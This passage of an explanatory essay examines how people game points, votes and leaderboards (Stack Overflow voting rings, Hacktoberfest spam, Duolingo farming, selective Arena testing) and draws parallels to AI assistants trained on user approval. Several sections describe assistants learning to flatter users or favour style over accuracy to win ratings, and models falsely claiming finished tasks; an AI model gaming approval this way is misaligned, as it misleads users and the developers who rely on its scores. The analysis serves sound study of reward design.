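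Contributors also have motives of their own, and Holmstrom and Milgrom assume that people will do some work without any incentive. If the contributor in the example values each unit of benefit to readers at s, out of pride or kindness, and the points for one answer are worth p, then careful work is worth 10p + 8s to them and hasty work 20p + 4s. They switch to hasty answers only if p is greater than 0.4s, so smaller rewards don't change how carefully they work. The switch could still benefit the site if points persuaded this person to spend more than 20 hours a week there instead of ten, because readers would then get more from the hasty answers than they had from the careful ones.

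Holmstrom and Milgrom derive the best rate of pay, α, for a measurable task when a second task is impossible to measure:

α = (B₁ − B₂ · C₁₂/C₂₂) / (1 + rσ² · (C₁₁ − C₁₂²/C₂₂))

B₁ and B₂ are what the employer gains from slightly more effort on the measurable and the unmeasurable task. C₁₁ and C₂₂ measure how quickly each task becomes more burdensome as the worker does more of it, and C₁₂ measures how much more burdensome work on one task makes the other. The worker's dislike of risk is r, and σ² is the measurement error.

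Most of the argument about points and quality depends on C₁₂. If the two tasks compete for the same hours, C₁₂ is positive and the employer should pay less for the measurable one, because weakening that reward is the only way to encourage the other task. If doing one task makes the other easier, C₁₂ is negative and the employer should pay more. Answering quickly and answering well compete for time, but someone who answers hundreds of questions may also get better at it.

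In extreme cases, it is best to offer no bonus at all. Holmstrom and Milgrom imagine a homeowner who can check whether a builder finishes on time but not whether the builder works carefully. If the job is worthless without care and the builder can shift effort freely between speed and care, any bonus for finishing on time draws all the effort to speed, so the homeowner does best to pay a fixed price. Employers can also monitor quality directly, or give the easily measured tasks to one person and the rest to another.

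### Easy answers and copied code

Contributors who want points quickly can seek out questions that almost anyone could answer. Roy, Singh and colleagues (2018), in *Identifying Reputation Collectors in Community Question Answering (CQA) Sites*, looked for such contributors on nine Stack Exchange sites. They counted an answer as low-quality if its score was zero or below, which was true of 16.7% of the 142,191 answers on the Programmers site. There, 336 users had written a low-quality answer that the asker accepted. The researchers narrowed these down to 161 "reputation collectors", who had several accepted answers and mostly helped people with below-average reputation.

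The 161 users were 0.09% of the site's total but wrote 14.8% of its low-quality answers. They also wrote 17.8% of the answers to questions the site had closed as duplicates. Across the nine sites, about 1% of users wrote 19% of the low-quality answers.

These figures look worse than they are. Roy and colleagues compare the collectors' 14.8% with their share of users, but most users of such sites write little or nothing, so their share of all answers would be a fairer comparison. The selection also guaranteed part of the result, because the group included only users with at least one low-scoring answer. An answer without votes may be correct but obscure. Roy and colleagues infer the motive from the pattern, but someone who likes helping beginners would leave much the same record.

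In *How Reliable is the Crowdsourced Knowledge of Security Implementation?*, Fischer, Wang and colleagues (2019) judged the quality of Stack Overflow answers without using votes. They collected answers with Java code for security tasks such as encrypting data, kept code that appeared on the site at least twice in similar form, and checked it by hand against a list of known weaknesses. Of 1,429 answers, 644 (45%) contained insecure code. Among answers about connecting securely to a server, 70% did.

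Neither votes nor acceptance distinguished secure code from insecure code. Insecure answers had an average score of 14 and secure ones 5, but a rank-based test found no significant difference (p = 0.97), so a few very popular answers probably explain the gap. Among the answers that askers had accepted, 45% were insecure, the same share as in the whole sample. One popular piece of code immediately removes an error message by making a program trust any server, which leaves the connection open to attack. Fischer and colleagues think people voted for it because it was simple and seemed to work. Some other answers recommended methods that were well regarded at the time but that researchers later broke.

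Fischer and colleagues also looked at why the same code kept reappearing. The most common secure snippet, for logging an Android app into Facebook, turned up in 65 answers by different people. Askers accepted only 18 of them, and most of the others were relevant but did not solve the problem. Another 109 users had reused code across their own answers. Of the 103 pairs of these copies that the researchers checked, 46 did not directly answer the question. The researchers suggest that these users wanted points, since each extra answer is another chance of a vote. They found nobody who seemed to be misleading people on purpose.

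Points may well encourage this sort of copying, but people also give hasty advice without any reward. Neither study compares the site with a version that has no points, so neither can show that points cause the copying.

### Whether reputation shows expertise

A high reputation on Stack Overflow doesn't always indicate expertise, because users also earn points from upvotes on their questions. In *Is reputation on Stack Overflow always a good indicator for users' expertise?*, Wang, German and colleagues examined how 93,053 users with at least 1,000 points had earned them by March 2017. Of these users, 78.5% had earned most of their points from upvotes on answers, and 13.8% from upvotes on questions. One user had earned 89% of their 38,202 points from a single question. The share of users who earned most of their points from questions has probably grown since the company doubled the value of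 question upvotes in 2019.

A good question can help thousands of readers, so the points for asking one are deserved, but they are poor evidence that the asker can answer questions. *Gender Differences in Participation and Reward on Stack Overflow* (2018) suggests that moderation and software for detecting duplicates have probably made it harder to build a reputation on repetitive questions.

Answers also earn points unevenly. For the typical user in Wang and colleagues' sample, 35% of answers earned nothing and a single answer earned 12% of all their points. Wang and colleagues propose a "v-index", which is 10 for someone who has ten answers with at least ten upvotes each. This would reduce the influence of one lucky answer but would still reward popularity. A literature review, *Exploring Research Interest in Stack Overflow* (2020), mentions a proposal by Anand and Ravichandran to measure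 quality and popularity separately.

Writing many answers does not seem to indicate skill either. According to *Can you Trust the Trend* (2018), among Stack Exchange users with equal reputation, those who had earned it with fewer answers were more likely to have their next answer accepted, although this did not hold for users with very high reputation. The finding counts against the hope that users write better answers with practice. Roy and colleagues also identified a group they call caretakers, who write well-received answers to questions from established users. On Programmers, the caretakers averaged 380 points and the reputation collectors 494.

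Reputation does carry some information, though. Wang and colleagues found that, up to about 40,000 points, people with more points had generally earned a larger share of them by answering questions. Fischer and colleagues report that 34% of security answers from "trusted users", who have at least 20,000 points, were insecure, and their counts imply that the figure for everyone else was 47%.

### Experiments with awards and upvotes

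Several researchers have tested the effects of recognition by giving it to contributors at random.

Wikipedia's editors can thank each other with a "barnstar", a picture that they post on the recipient's page. In *Experimental Study of Informal Rewards in Peer Production*, Restivo and van de Rijt (2012) chose 200 editors who were among the most productive 1% of active editors and had never received a barnstar, and gave barnstars to half of them. Over the next 90 days, the recipients' median productivity, measured in edits to articles, was 60% higher than the control group's. Both groups slowed down, as people usually do after an unusually busy period, but the recipients slowed down less. Twelve recipients later received barnstars from other editors, compared with two editors in the control group, even though the twelve had been no more productive than other recipients.

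When Restivo and van de Rijt repeated the experiment in 2014 with editors at several levels of activity, only the most active 1% did more work after receiving a barnstar. Less active editors were more likely to stop contributing if they received one.

In Gallus's experiment, by contrast, beginners who received an award were more likely to stay active. Each month for 11 months, 150 newcomers to the German-language Wikipedia received an "Edelweiss with Star" from a group of respected editors. The study covered 4,007 newcomers, and 42% of the recipients were active the following month, compared with 35% of the rest. The difference shrank over the following year and was no longer significant in the fifth quarter. The results might conflict because the Edelweiss came from an official project to honour newcomers, while a barnstar is an informal gift between editors. But nobody has tested that explanation,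 and Gallus warns against drawing strong conclusions before others have repeated the study.

Gallus measured whether people came back and what they did, rather than how many edits they made, because one person can save a whole article in a single edit while another saves after every corrected comma. Recipients were more likely to edit articles (36% against 32%), discuss them with other editors (19% against 13%), and help with rules and administration (8% against 6%). The last two increased even though they are the kind of tedious, poorly measured work that, according to multitask theory, a badly designed reward would displace.

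Users of the discussion site Reddit can pay to give a post a Gold award. In an experiment by Burtch and colleagues, Gold led recipients to post more, but also to write posts similar to those that had won it, according to a summary in *Good Question!* (Wachs, Röseler and colleagues, 2026).

In 2022, Wachs and colleagues tested a very small reward by giving zero, one or two anonymous upvotes to new questions by 22,856 Stack Overflow users. Within four weeks, 28.8% of those given an upvote had asked another question, compared with 27.1% of the control group, and 18.4% had answered someone else's question, compared with 16.3%. After 12 weeks the effect on asking had disappeared, but the upvoted users were still 6.4% more likely to have answered a question. More of the control group's questions disappeared from the site before the follow-up. On the most pessimistic assumption about the missing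 users, the separate effects on asking and answering could be zero, but the effects of a single upvote would remain.

An upvote also moves a question up the site's rankings, which makes a reply more likely. Wachs and colleagues estimate that getting a reply explains at most about 20% of the effect on asking, but perhaps as much as two-thirds of the effect on answering. People who have received help seem more willing to give it. A second upvote made no detectable difference, though the experiment was too small to rule out a modest effect from it. This suggests the acknowledgement mattered more than the ten points that came with it.

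The two Wikipedia awards were unexpected and appeared to come from an appreciative person, and no published rule tied them to a number of edits. People who do not know how to earn another award have no obvious reason to neglect one task for another, so the multitask problem is less likely to arise. It becomes more likely once people start guessing what the award was for, as the Reddit users apparently did. Gallus adds that awards lose their value if they become common.

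Goes, Guo and Lin found that members of a question-and-answer site, who could see the next rank coming, worked harder as they approached it and did much less once they had it. Telling people that they rank well can also reduce their effort. Gallus cites evidence from another online community that volunteers may conclude they have "done enough" when they learn that they contribute more than average.

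None of the award or upvote experiments assessed the quality of the work. Restivo and van de Rijt counted edits, Gallus recorded who stayed and what they worked on, and Wachs and colleagues say they can draw no conclusions about quality. The best evidence in favour of rewards therefore comes from controlled experiments that mostly measured quantity. The evidence against rewards does concern quality, but it comes from studies without a control group.

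### Crowding-out and value capture

In the multitask problem, people want the same things as before but respond to a new reward. Psychologists and economists have also proposed that a reward can change what people want. In motivation crowding-out, a reward weakens someone's own reasons for doing a task. The person may feel controlled by the reward, or feel that accepting it makes a kind act look selfish.

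In the earlier example, a contributor with s = 1 keeps writing careful answers when the reward is worth 0.3 per answer, because they would start rushing only above 0.4. If the reward halves their pride, to s = 0.5, that threshold falls to 0.2 and the same reward makes them rush. This crowding-out would not automatically reverse if the site abolished its points.

The evidence for crowding-out mostly concerns money. Gallus notes that small payments to volunteers often work worse than no payment, and Wachs and colleagues cite research by Khern-am-nuai and colleagues on paid reviews as evidence that money tends to displace people's own motives. Symbolic recognition can strengthen those motives instead. If the Edelweiss had crowded out the newcomers' interest in Wikipedia, recipients should eventually have become less active than the other newcomers, but over five quarters they never did. Points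 fall between money and a medal, because users can't spend them but the site promises them in advance and counts them precisely, so it is hard to predict from these studies how much crowding-out they cause.

The philosopher C. Thi Nguyen describes a different change, which he calls value capture. A person with rich and subtle values enters a setting that offers a simplified version of them, usually a number, and begins to reason with the number instead. His examples include step counts, grade averages and likes on Twitter. A programmer might join Stack Overflow to help people and, two years later, regard an hour with a confused beginner as wasted because it earned no points. This isn't crowding-out, because the programmer is as keen as ever. The same could happen to a team that sets out to build a helpful assistant and gradually comes to define "helpful" as whatever raises the share of thumbs-up.

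Nguyen's main objection is that working out what one cares about is part of running one's own life, and a captured person leaves that work to whoever designed the score. Designers choose measures that are easy to compare across many people, and these measures rarely suit any one person exactly.

One reply is that people often adopt a crude number on purpose. Someone who wants to be healthier may use a step count to get out of the house, and can drop it when it stops helping. Another is that values sometimes change for the better. A newcomer whose rambling answers get no votes may learn to write clearly, and from the outside this looks much like capture. It is also unclear how common capture is. Many winners of the Electorate badge kept voting as usual, and upvotes on questions made users in Wachs and colleagues' experiment more likely to help others. But none of these researchers set out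 to measure values, and people whose values have changed may not notice.

### What earlier training does in place of pride

A new reward can weaken useful habits that an assistant learned in earlier training, such as correcting a user's mistake, even though the assistant has no intrinsic motivation to lose.

Suppose a company scores answers partly on accuracy and partly on predicted approval. A frank answer gets 0.9 for accuracy and 0.5 for approval, and a pleasing one gets 0.7 and 0.6. If approval makes up half of the total, the frank answer scores higher, by 0.70 to 0.65. If approval makes up more than two-thirds, the pleasing answer scores higher, and at 80% it leads by 0.62 to 0.58. This is Holmstrom and Milgrom's problem, and their remedy of weakening the reward for the easily measured part applies directly. A similar effect may explain why helpfulness fell when Meta trained an assistant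 on hearts.

If the company cannot measure accuracy, only the KL penalty keeps the assistant to its frank habits, as pride might keep a contributor to theirs. The multitask trade-off is harsher for a model in one respect. Points may persuade a person to spend more hours on a site, which can make up for some carelessness, but a model has no extra hours to give. It can write longer answers, but the company would also have to measure whether these help.

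Crowding-out in people depends on what a reward means to them, and a model's training objective has no equivalent. But models can lose good habits in a more mechanical way. The same weights serve many purposes, so training a network on something new can damage what it learned before, even if the new reward never penalized the old behaviour. Machine-learning researchers call this catastrophic forgetting. Developers can reduce it by mixing earlier tasks into the new training, though a similar approach probably wouldn't restore a volunteer's enthusiasm.

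Value capture is harder to apply to AI models, because Nguyen has in mind someone who deliberates about what matters and then defers to a number. If a model flatters more after training on approval, it may have come to represent approval as a goal, or flattering phrases may just have become more probable. Its answers to ordinary questions could look the same either way, but in unfamiliar situations a model that aimed at approval might find new ways to get it, while a model with a flattering habit would repeat the old ones.

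## How people game points and leaderboards

Gaming a reward system can mean anything from hard work to fraud. Stack Overflow's Copy Editor badge requires 500 edits to posts. A contributor who corrects 500 real mistakes is doing more of what the site meant to reward, even if they spend less time answering questions. Another who makes 500 needless comma changes also meets the requirement, but the work is worthless. Someone who gets friends to vote for whatever they post makes the votes themselves an unreliable measure of quality.

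These problems need different remedies. If users are putting effort into the wrong tasks, a site can change what it awards points for. To stop worthless edits and vote trading between friends, someone has to review the edits and check who cast the votes.

### Empty work under a simple rule

Hacktoberfest is an annual event at which DigitalOcean, a cloud-computing company, encourages people to contribute to open-source software. In 2020, participants earned a free T-shirt for making four qualifying pull requests. A pull request is a proposed change that a project's maintainers, often volunteers, review and accept or reject. According to *Overcoming spam during Hacktoberfest*, a YouTube video that year taught thousands of people to make worthless pull requests. Domenic (2020) published a screenshot of a pull request that only added the heading "Great Work" to the introductory page of the HTML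 Standard.

Such a request takes a minute to make but takes up more of other people's time. InfoQ's *hacked off hacktoberfest* (2020) quotes a maintainer who had helped close 11 spam requests on one project in a single day. Each request notified the project's 485 followers, for a total of more than 5,000 notifications.

*#Shitoberfest* (Ong, 2020) quotes a DigitalOcean figure that maintainers had marked at least 4% of participants' requests as invalid or spam by the afternoon of 1 October. The true share was probably higher, because the event had just begun and the figure includes only the requests that maintainers had found time to label. Even so, most participants may well have been making an honest attempt, and a small minority was enough to cause an uproar.

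DigitalOcean responded by limiting the event to projects that had signed up for it and counting new pull requests only if a maintainer merged, approved or specially labelled them (*announcing hacktoberfest 2020*, 2020). Bad requests had previously counted unless a maintainer acted to stop them, so the change kept spammers from benefiting when maintainers were short of time.

Learners on Duolingo, a language-learning app, have found similar shortcuts. The app awards experience points for lessons and places learners in weekly leagues of 30, where low scorers can drop to a lower league. For *When Gamification Spoils Your Learning*, Hadi Mogavi, Haq and colleagues (2022) collected more than 30,000 posts and comments from Duolingo's forums and interviewed 15 learners. Some people repeated the same stories, or the first lesson, because these earned points with little effort. One interviewee described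 "seeing real learning as an obstacle to my success in gamification".

The leagues made this worse. One learner complained of dropping out of the top league after earning "only" 800 points in a week. Duolingo's settings page labeled 50 points a day an "extreme" goal, which adds up to 350 a week. Another learner cheated after concluding that everyone else in the league was cheating.

The study cannot show how common any of this is, because Hadi Mogavi and colleagues searched the forums for words such as "cheat" and "misuse" and interviewed only people who had misused the system. Links I Would Gchat You's *when gamification goes too far* describes an extreme case, a user who won the top league 90 weeks in a row. This user switches among nine languages to find the activities that give the most points, and leaves dozens of lessons almost finished to complete them quickly when the points are most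 useful.

Duolingo has not relied on points to measure learning. Even learners' answers in ordinary lessons are a poor measure, according to *Methods for Language Learning Assessment at Scale* (Portnoff, Gustafson and colleagues, 2021), because learners choose what to study and how often to repeat it. The company therefore added separate test items to the app. People can still farm points, but this does not distort the company's measure of what they have learned. Duolingo has also raised the points for ordinary lessons, but the system is still very easy to game, according to *has duolingo finally fixed xp* in the fan newsletter Duoplanet.

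### Vote fraud on Stack Overflow

People received T-shirts and experience points for completing an action, with little or no check on its value. On Stack Overflow, a contributor who wants points without doing useful work usually has to deceive or bypass the voters.

To find out how people do this, Mazloomzadeh and colleagues searched for "voting ring" in March 2018 on two sites where users discuss the running of Stack Overflow and its sister sites. They read a random sample of 1,697 of the 8,551 results. Only 74 of these posts described a type of fraud. Four types raise the cheat's own standing.

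| Type | How it works |
|---|---|
| Voting ring | Friends, or one person with several accounts, vote for each other's posts |
| Bounty gaming | An asker gives a bounty to a friend instead of the best answer, or offers one to attract votes worth more than it cost |
| Badge hunting | A group votes a question down to −5, then votes a member's answer up to 20 to win the Reversal badge |
| Edit gaming | A contributor makes trivial edits at two points each |

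Edit gaming is a form of empty work, since the editor doesn't need an accomplice. Users also described revenge voting, in which someone downvotes an opponent's posts, and groups that conspire to close other people's questions. Voting rings came up most often, but "voting ring" was the search term, so this is weak evidence of how common they are.

A voting ring can start with brand-new accounts. One member asks a question, another answers it, and the asker accepts the answer, which earns the answerer exactly enough points to start upvoting. One moderator reported a flood of accounts, apparently belonging to students at a single university, that posted terrible questions, answered them with mostly plagiarized text and voted for one another.

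Stack Overflow does not publish who voted for whom, so Mazloomzadeh and colleagues looked for rings in the public record of questions and answers. They took every pair of users who had each answered at least one of the other's questions, which gave them 21,072 people and about 50,000 answers. They then linked each asker to each answerer and used a standard method to divide the resulting network into tightly knit groups. The method searches for the division with the highest modularity:

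Q = (1/2m) · Σ ( Aᵢⱼ − kᵢkⱼ/2m )

The sum covers pairs of users in the same group. Aᵢⱼ is the number of answers that users i and j have given each other, kᵢ is the number of answers linking user i to anyone, and m is the number of answers in the whole network. The term kᵢkⱼ/2m is the number of answers expected between i and j if people answered each other at random. Suppose two users have exchanged 13 answers and have no other links. If m is 50,000, the expected number is 13 × 13/100,000, or about 0.002. The two users have exchanged far more than that, so the method puts them in the same group.

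Friends and colleagues also form tight groups, so the algorithm applies further tests. Its most accurate version flags a group if it has no links to the rest of the network and its members have given each other at least eight answers, each within 24 hours of the question. This version flagged 37 groups with 111 members in total, and Stack Overflow had at some point cancelled votes for 73% of these people. Versions that looked for near-identical questions did worse, at 41% to 46%.

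A second algorithm looks for individuals whose points rise unusually fast. In a sample of users who gained more than 130 times the average over three months, 87% had lost points through cancelled votes, compared with 7% in a sample of users whose gains were merely above average.

The 87% is weaker evidence than it looks. The average gain was about 15 points, so the algorithm flags anyone who earns roughly 2,000 points in three months. Two upvotes a day would be nearly enough, and a respected expert could collect those on old answers without posting anything new. Users can also lose points without any fraud, because the site may cancel a voter's past votes when that person closes their account. The more votes someone has, the more likely it is that at least one came from such an account. Among flagged users who had lost points, those flagged by the second algorithm had 19,190 points on average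 and had lost 147 (under 1%), while those flagged by the group-based algorithm had 5,501 and had lost 260 (nearly 5%). The group-based algorithm therefore seems better at finding fraud, though the data in both accuracy studies also left out users whom the site had already banned.

### How Stack Overflow defends its votes

Stack Overflow began cancelling suspicious votes within months of its launch. The site's *More Voting Anomalies* describes a daily program that cancels votes that depart too far from normal patterns. The clearest sign of manipulation is one person voting on many of another's posts in a short time. Cancelling the votes restores the score exactly, but the program can miss people who are patient. One user reported two mass downvote attacks and two quieter ones, in which the attacker downvoted only three or four of the user's best questions. The program can also cancel sincere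 votes, such as those of a reader who finds one excellent answer and then votes for everything else its author wrote.

The company also deletes duplicate accounts that people create to vote for themselves, and cancels their votes. This does not catch rings of different people who vote for each other. Duplicate accounts and voting rings are hard to tell apart. In one case, a moderator deleted one account and suspended another because they did little except answer and vote for each other.

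The limit of 200 points a day slows a voting ring down without stopping it. A new account needs 13 upvotes to reach the 125 points required to vote down, and a ring can provide those upvotes in an afternoon. The limit applies to each account, so a ring with ten members can still collect 2,000 points a day. Honest contributors also miss out on points because of the limit when an answer becomes unexpectedly popular.

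Finally, the company keeps its detection rules secret so that users cannot plan around them. But a ring can still learn what the program misses by voting in several ways and checking the next day which votes survived. Secrecy also makes it hard for honest users to learn why they lost points, and for outsiders to check whether the rules are fair.

At first the company promised to remove fraudulent votes without banning anyone. Moderators later became stricter, and in 2016 one deleted the account of a voting ring member who had contributed little else, but only warned the members who had done more for the site. Mazloomzadeh and colleagues found users who had lost points repeatedly, in one case 78 times, and were still active. They suggest that those who run a site that depends on participation may be reluctant to ban people.

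None of these measures addresses the copied answers and easy questions described in the previous section, because a real reader's vote for a poor answer is still a genuine vote.

### Leaderboards where AI developers compete

AI developers compete for users' votes too. Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley started Arena, formerly Chatbot Arena, in 2023. Anyone can type a prompt there, see answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. Developers are in the same position as contributors to a gamified reputation system, and a high rank brings them publicity.

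Arena turns votes into scores with the Bradley–Terry model, under which the chance that model A beats model B depends only on the difference between their scores:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((s_B − s_A)/400))

A lead of 100 points means that voters prefer A 64% of the time, and a lead of 17 points means 52%.

Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, examined two million of these contests and 243 models. They found that some developers had tested many unreleased versions of a model on the site and published only the score of the one they released. Meta had 27 private versions on the main leaderboard in the run-up to its Llama 4 release, and Google had ten over three months. The study found none from academic laboratories. Several of the researchers disclosed that they worked at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard.

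Picking the best of many scores gives a developer an advantage even if all the versions are equally good. Each measured score is the true score plus a random error, and the highest of several probably has a positive error. If the errors follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ, the best of two identical versions scores on average 0.56σ too high, the best of ten 1.5σ and the best of 27 about 2σ.

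Singh and colleagues tested this by entering the same small Cohere model twice under different names. The two entries scored 1,069 and 1,052, with four other models between them. Each score had a margin of error of about 21 points, which suggests that σ was around 11. At that σ, the best of 27 identical versions would gain about 22 points from luck alone.

Arena, the leaderboard's operator, objected in *our response* that the two scores were within the expected margin of error. That is true, but a developer who chooses the best score is exploiting that random error. Arena's better argument is that the advantage shrinks as a released model collects new votes. It estimated the advantage at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes. If those votes eventually make up a tenth of the model's total, only about one point will remain. Arena also pointed out that the paper's much larger simulated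 gains depend on how widely the researchers assumed scores vary. The paper also reports these gains inconsistently, giving about 100 points for ten versions in one place and about 50 for twenty in another.

Fresh votes will not remove the advantage of choosing among versions that really differ. Singh and colleagues also entered two versions of a larger Cohere model, both of which had done well in the company's own tests. They scored 1,097 and 1,059, with nine models ranked between them. Some of that gap may be luck, but some of it probably reflects what Arena's voters like. Arena considers this kind of selection good because it helps developers find their best model. That depends on whether the version voters prefer is also the most useful one for everyone else.

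Developers can see the prompts that users send to their models on Arena, and Singh and colleagues estimate that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of all Arena data. When the researchers raised the share of Arena data in a model's training from zero to 70%, its win rate on ArenaHard, a test built from Arena prompts, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. Its performance on other tasks improved little. Arena replied that ArenaHard has only 500 prompts and uses a language model as the judge, so the result may not apply to human voters.

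Arena denied favouring large companies, saying that its testing policy had been public since March 2024, that any developer could use it, and that Cohere itself had tested nine models. The software developer Simon Willison found an earlier reply from Arena disappointing because it avoided the main point, that developers could pick their best score and hide the rest. Singh and colleagues wanted Arena to publish every score permanently and limit private versions, perhaps to three at a time. Arena instead promised that if a developer had tested more than ten versions at once, it would label the model's score "provisional" until the model had received 2,000 new votes. The new votes help correct a score that was high by luck, but the public still doesn't learn how many versions did badly.

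Voters may also reward style over accuracy. Surge AI, which sells rival evaluations, describes a version of Llama 4 Maverick that Meta had tuned for the leaderboard. When asked the time, the model responded with bullet points, bold text and emojis but didn't answer the question. Surge disagreed with 52% of the 500 Arena votes it reviewed, and argues that users prefer impressive-looking answers over correct ones.

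The 52% disagreement rate is hard to interpret. If people voted at random, Surge would disagree with about half of all votes, but every model would also have roughly the same score. Arena's scores do differ, so either voters consistently like something that Surge's reviewers don't, or the sample contained many close calls. The figure also doesn't separate the effects of length, formatting and tone. *Peeking Behind Closed Doors* (2025) warns that developers can fit models to the formats popular on the leaderboard, but it doesn't measure this effect.

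Arena now earns $100 million a year from paid evaluations, according to Constantin's *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (2026). In October 2026 it raised $200 million at a valuation of $3.1 billion, according to IT之家's *短短10个月几乎翻倍，AI模型评测平台Arena估值升至31亿美元* (2026). Its customers include AI developers that it ranks. This gives Arena a reason not to offend them, though it does not prove bias.

Scores at the top are also close. In the week of 16 to 22 November 2026, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon led with 1,527 points, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 came seventh with 1,503, according to IT之家's *AI大模型周榜* (2026). Under the Bradley–Terry formula, voters would choose the leader over the seventh-placed model only about 53% of the time. An extra 11 points could move a model up several places.

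Arena has added a separate ranking for whether models take unrequested actions, attribute statements to the wrong source or falsely claim to have finished a task. A pleasant style should help models less in this ranking if the raters check the work.

### Why detection works differently for a trained model

Stack Overflow and Arena can hold someone responsible for gaming. A member of a voting ring on Stack Overflow has broken a published rule, usually knowingly, and the site can cancel the votes or close the account. Arena could similarly refuse to list a developer that broke its rules on private testing.

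A model that learns to flatter users during training breaks no rule of the reward system, because the system rewards flattery. When Meta trained an assistant on hearts from users, the assistant began to write farewell messages that attracted hearts. Every heart could have come from a sincere user, in which case a search for fraudulent votes would have found none.

Methods like those of Mazloomzadeh and colleagues would not help much either, because they detect cheaters by comparing users with the honest majority. A trained model may behave the same way with everyone, in which case no single conversation stands out. Developers have to compare the model with its earlier version, or check its answers against something other than approval.

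The fault is also harder to correct in an AI model. When Stack Overflow cancels a vote, the author's score returns to what it would have been without that vote. Deleting misleading ratings after training doesn't change the model, so the company has to retrain it or go back to an earlier version.

Keeping the scoring rules secret offers little protection in training, because a model can learn what scores well without knowing the rules, much as a voting ring can learn from which of its votes are not removed. Developers could subtract reward whenever a detector flags flattery, but training would then favour any flattery the detector missed. DigitalOcean had a better solution, which was to leave the spammers' accounts alone and stop rewarding pull requests that no maintainer had approved. Developers could similarly make part of an assistant's reward depend on a check that an answer passes only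 if it is correct, however pleasing it is.

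## Who rates, and what their ratings measure

Votes can mislead even when nobody cheats. Most people who read an answer never rate it, and those who do may differ from the rest. Raters also respond to things other than quality, such as earlier votes, sympathy for the person they are rating, or the pleasure of being told they are right. They usually rate before they know how things turned out. For example, someone might give a thumbs-up to advice about a quarrel, then lose a friend a week later because they followed it.

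Carelessness is a smaller problem than shared bias, because random mistakes average out as more ratings are collected. Suppose 60% of users choose the better of two answers and the rest misread or press the wrong button. A majority of 101 independent raters will then pick the better answer about 98% of the time. But if 60% choose the worse answer because it flatters them, the majority will pick the worse one just as often, and collecting more ratings will only make that result look more certain.

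### The small share who rate

Votes on websites are scarce, as hearts are on Meta AI. *Random Voting Effects in Social-Digital Spaces* (2015), which reports an experiment on Reddit, notes what the researcher Eric Gilbert called the "widespread underprovision of votes" and suggests that this scarcity may be one reason a single vote has so much influence on Reddit.

A low response rate would do little harm if the people who responded were typical. Suppose 80% of an assistant's answers satisfy users. Satisfied users rate 1% of the time, and dissatisfied users rate 4% of the time. From 100,000 answers, the company gets 800 thumbs-up and 800 thumbs-down, so satisfaction appears to be 50%. If dissatisfied users later tire of complaining and also rate only 1% of the time, the share of thumbs-up rises to 80% even though the answers haven't changed.

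The direction of the error isn't obvious. *Reputation Inflation* (Filippas, Horton and Golden, 2020) cites research showing that dissatisfied customers of online marketplaces often leave no feedback, which makes sellers look better than they are. But *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) warns that users' ratings of Claude, Anthropic's assistant, may over-represent conversations that went wrong.

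The main danger for training is that different kinds of answer to the same question prompt different people to rate, and the assistant controls which kind it gives. If users who get working code close the window, while users who get the same code with warm encouragement stay to press thumbs-up, a reward model will learn to score code higher when it comes with encouragement.

### How one early vote changes later ones

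On most websites, people can see how others have voted before they vote. A comment may therefore have a high score because it is good, or because early upvotes influenced later voters. To separate these explanations, Lev Muchnik, Sinan Aral and Sean Taylor ran a five-month experiment, published in 2013, on a news site similar to Reddit. They randomly gave some new comments an upvote and others a downvote, and left the rest alone. The experiment covered 101,281 comments, according to MIT News.

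When the researchers gave a comment an upvote, the next person to see it was 32% more likely to upvote it too. By the end, these comments had scores 25% higher on average than comments the researchers had left alone. Downvotes had no lasting effect on scores. They attracted more downvotes, but other readers also added upvotes to correct them, and the two cancelled out.

An early upvote might have attracted friendlier voters. Taylor (2013), in *Science paper on Social Influence Bias*, explains that the researchers tested this by following the same users over time. The artificial votes made people more likely to vote, but the researchers found little evidence that they attracted a different type of person. Users in the same groups also changed how often they voted up rather than down, so at least part of the effect came from people changing their opinions. The effect appeared in discussions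 of politics, business, and culture and society, but not in those about economics or IT.

*Rating Effects on Social News Posts and Comments* (Glenski and Weninger, 2016) reports a similar experiment on Reddit. A program voted at random on new posts and comments, sometimes after a delay of up to an hour, and recorded their scores four days later. The results only partly agreed with the earlier ones.

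| What the researchers voted on | Effect of one upvote on the final score | Effect of one downvote |
|---|---|---|
| Comments on the news site | 25% higher | No lasting effect on average |
| Posts on Reddit | 11% higher | 5% lower |
| Comments on Reddit | No clear effect | 37% lower |

The results may differ because Reddit sorts posts and comments by score, whereas the first site sorted them by time. A downvote can push a Reddit comment down to where few people will see it, so its later score reflects a smaller audience as well as changed opinions. Reddit scores are also very uneven, so a few hugely popular comments can shift an average. The experiments show that one arbitrary vote can change a final score, but their results conflict on whether readers correct unfair downvotes.

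A private thumbs-up or thumbs-down on an assistant's answer is better evidence than a public vote in one respect, because the rater usually can't see other people's ratings and so can't be influenced by them. Glenski and Weninger describe earlier work by Wu and Huberman, who compared a site that showed previous ratings with one that hid them until after the user had voted. Opinions became either neutral or polarized on the site where people could see previous ratings.

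### Why marketplace ratings keep rising

Raters can also be too kind. Filippas and colleagues studied a large website where employers hire freelancers for remote work such as programming and data entry, then rate them out of five stars. The average rating rose from 3.74 at the start of 2007 to 4.85 in May 2016, and the share of perfect scores rose from 33% to 85%. Average ratings also rose in all four other marketplaces the researchers had data on.

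Filippas and colleagues checked whether freelancers had simply got better by looking for other signs of how satisfied employers were. For ten months the site had also asked employers for private feedback, which it said it would not show to freelancers or other employers. About 15% said in private that they would probably or definitely not hire the person again, but fewer than 4% gave three stars or less in public. Even among those who would definitely not rehire the freelancer, 28% publicly gave more than four stars. Almost nobody praised a freelancer in private and gave a bad rating in public. Over the ten months, private ratings fell while public ratings of the same jobs rose slightly.

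The researchers also trained a program on comments from early in the site's history to predict how many stars an employer gave based on what they wrote. Over about ten years, comments became more positive, which raised the predicted average from 3.96 to 4.25, but the actual average reached 4.86. By this estimate, about two-thirds of the increase was inflation, meaning higher ratings without greater satisfaction. The true share could be larger, since comments may have become more polite too. Employers who called work "terrible" gave it an average of 1.4 stars in 2008 and 2.4 stars in 2015.

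Filippas and colleagues explain inflation with a mathematical model in which harming a freelancer is unpleasant for the employer. Reporting bad work honestly is worth b to the employer. It also lowers the freelancer's future pay by Δw, and the employer feels a fraction c of that loss, whether as guilt or as the nuisance of dealing with complaints. The employer is honest only if b is greater than c · Δw. The loss of pay depends on how many other employers are honest:

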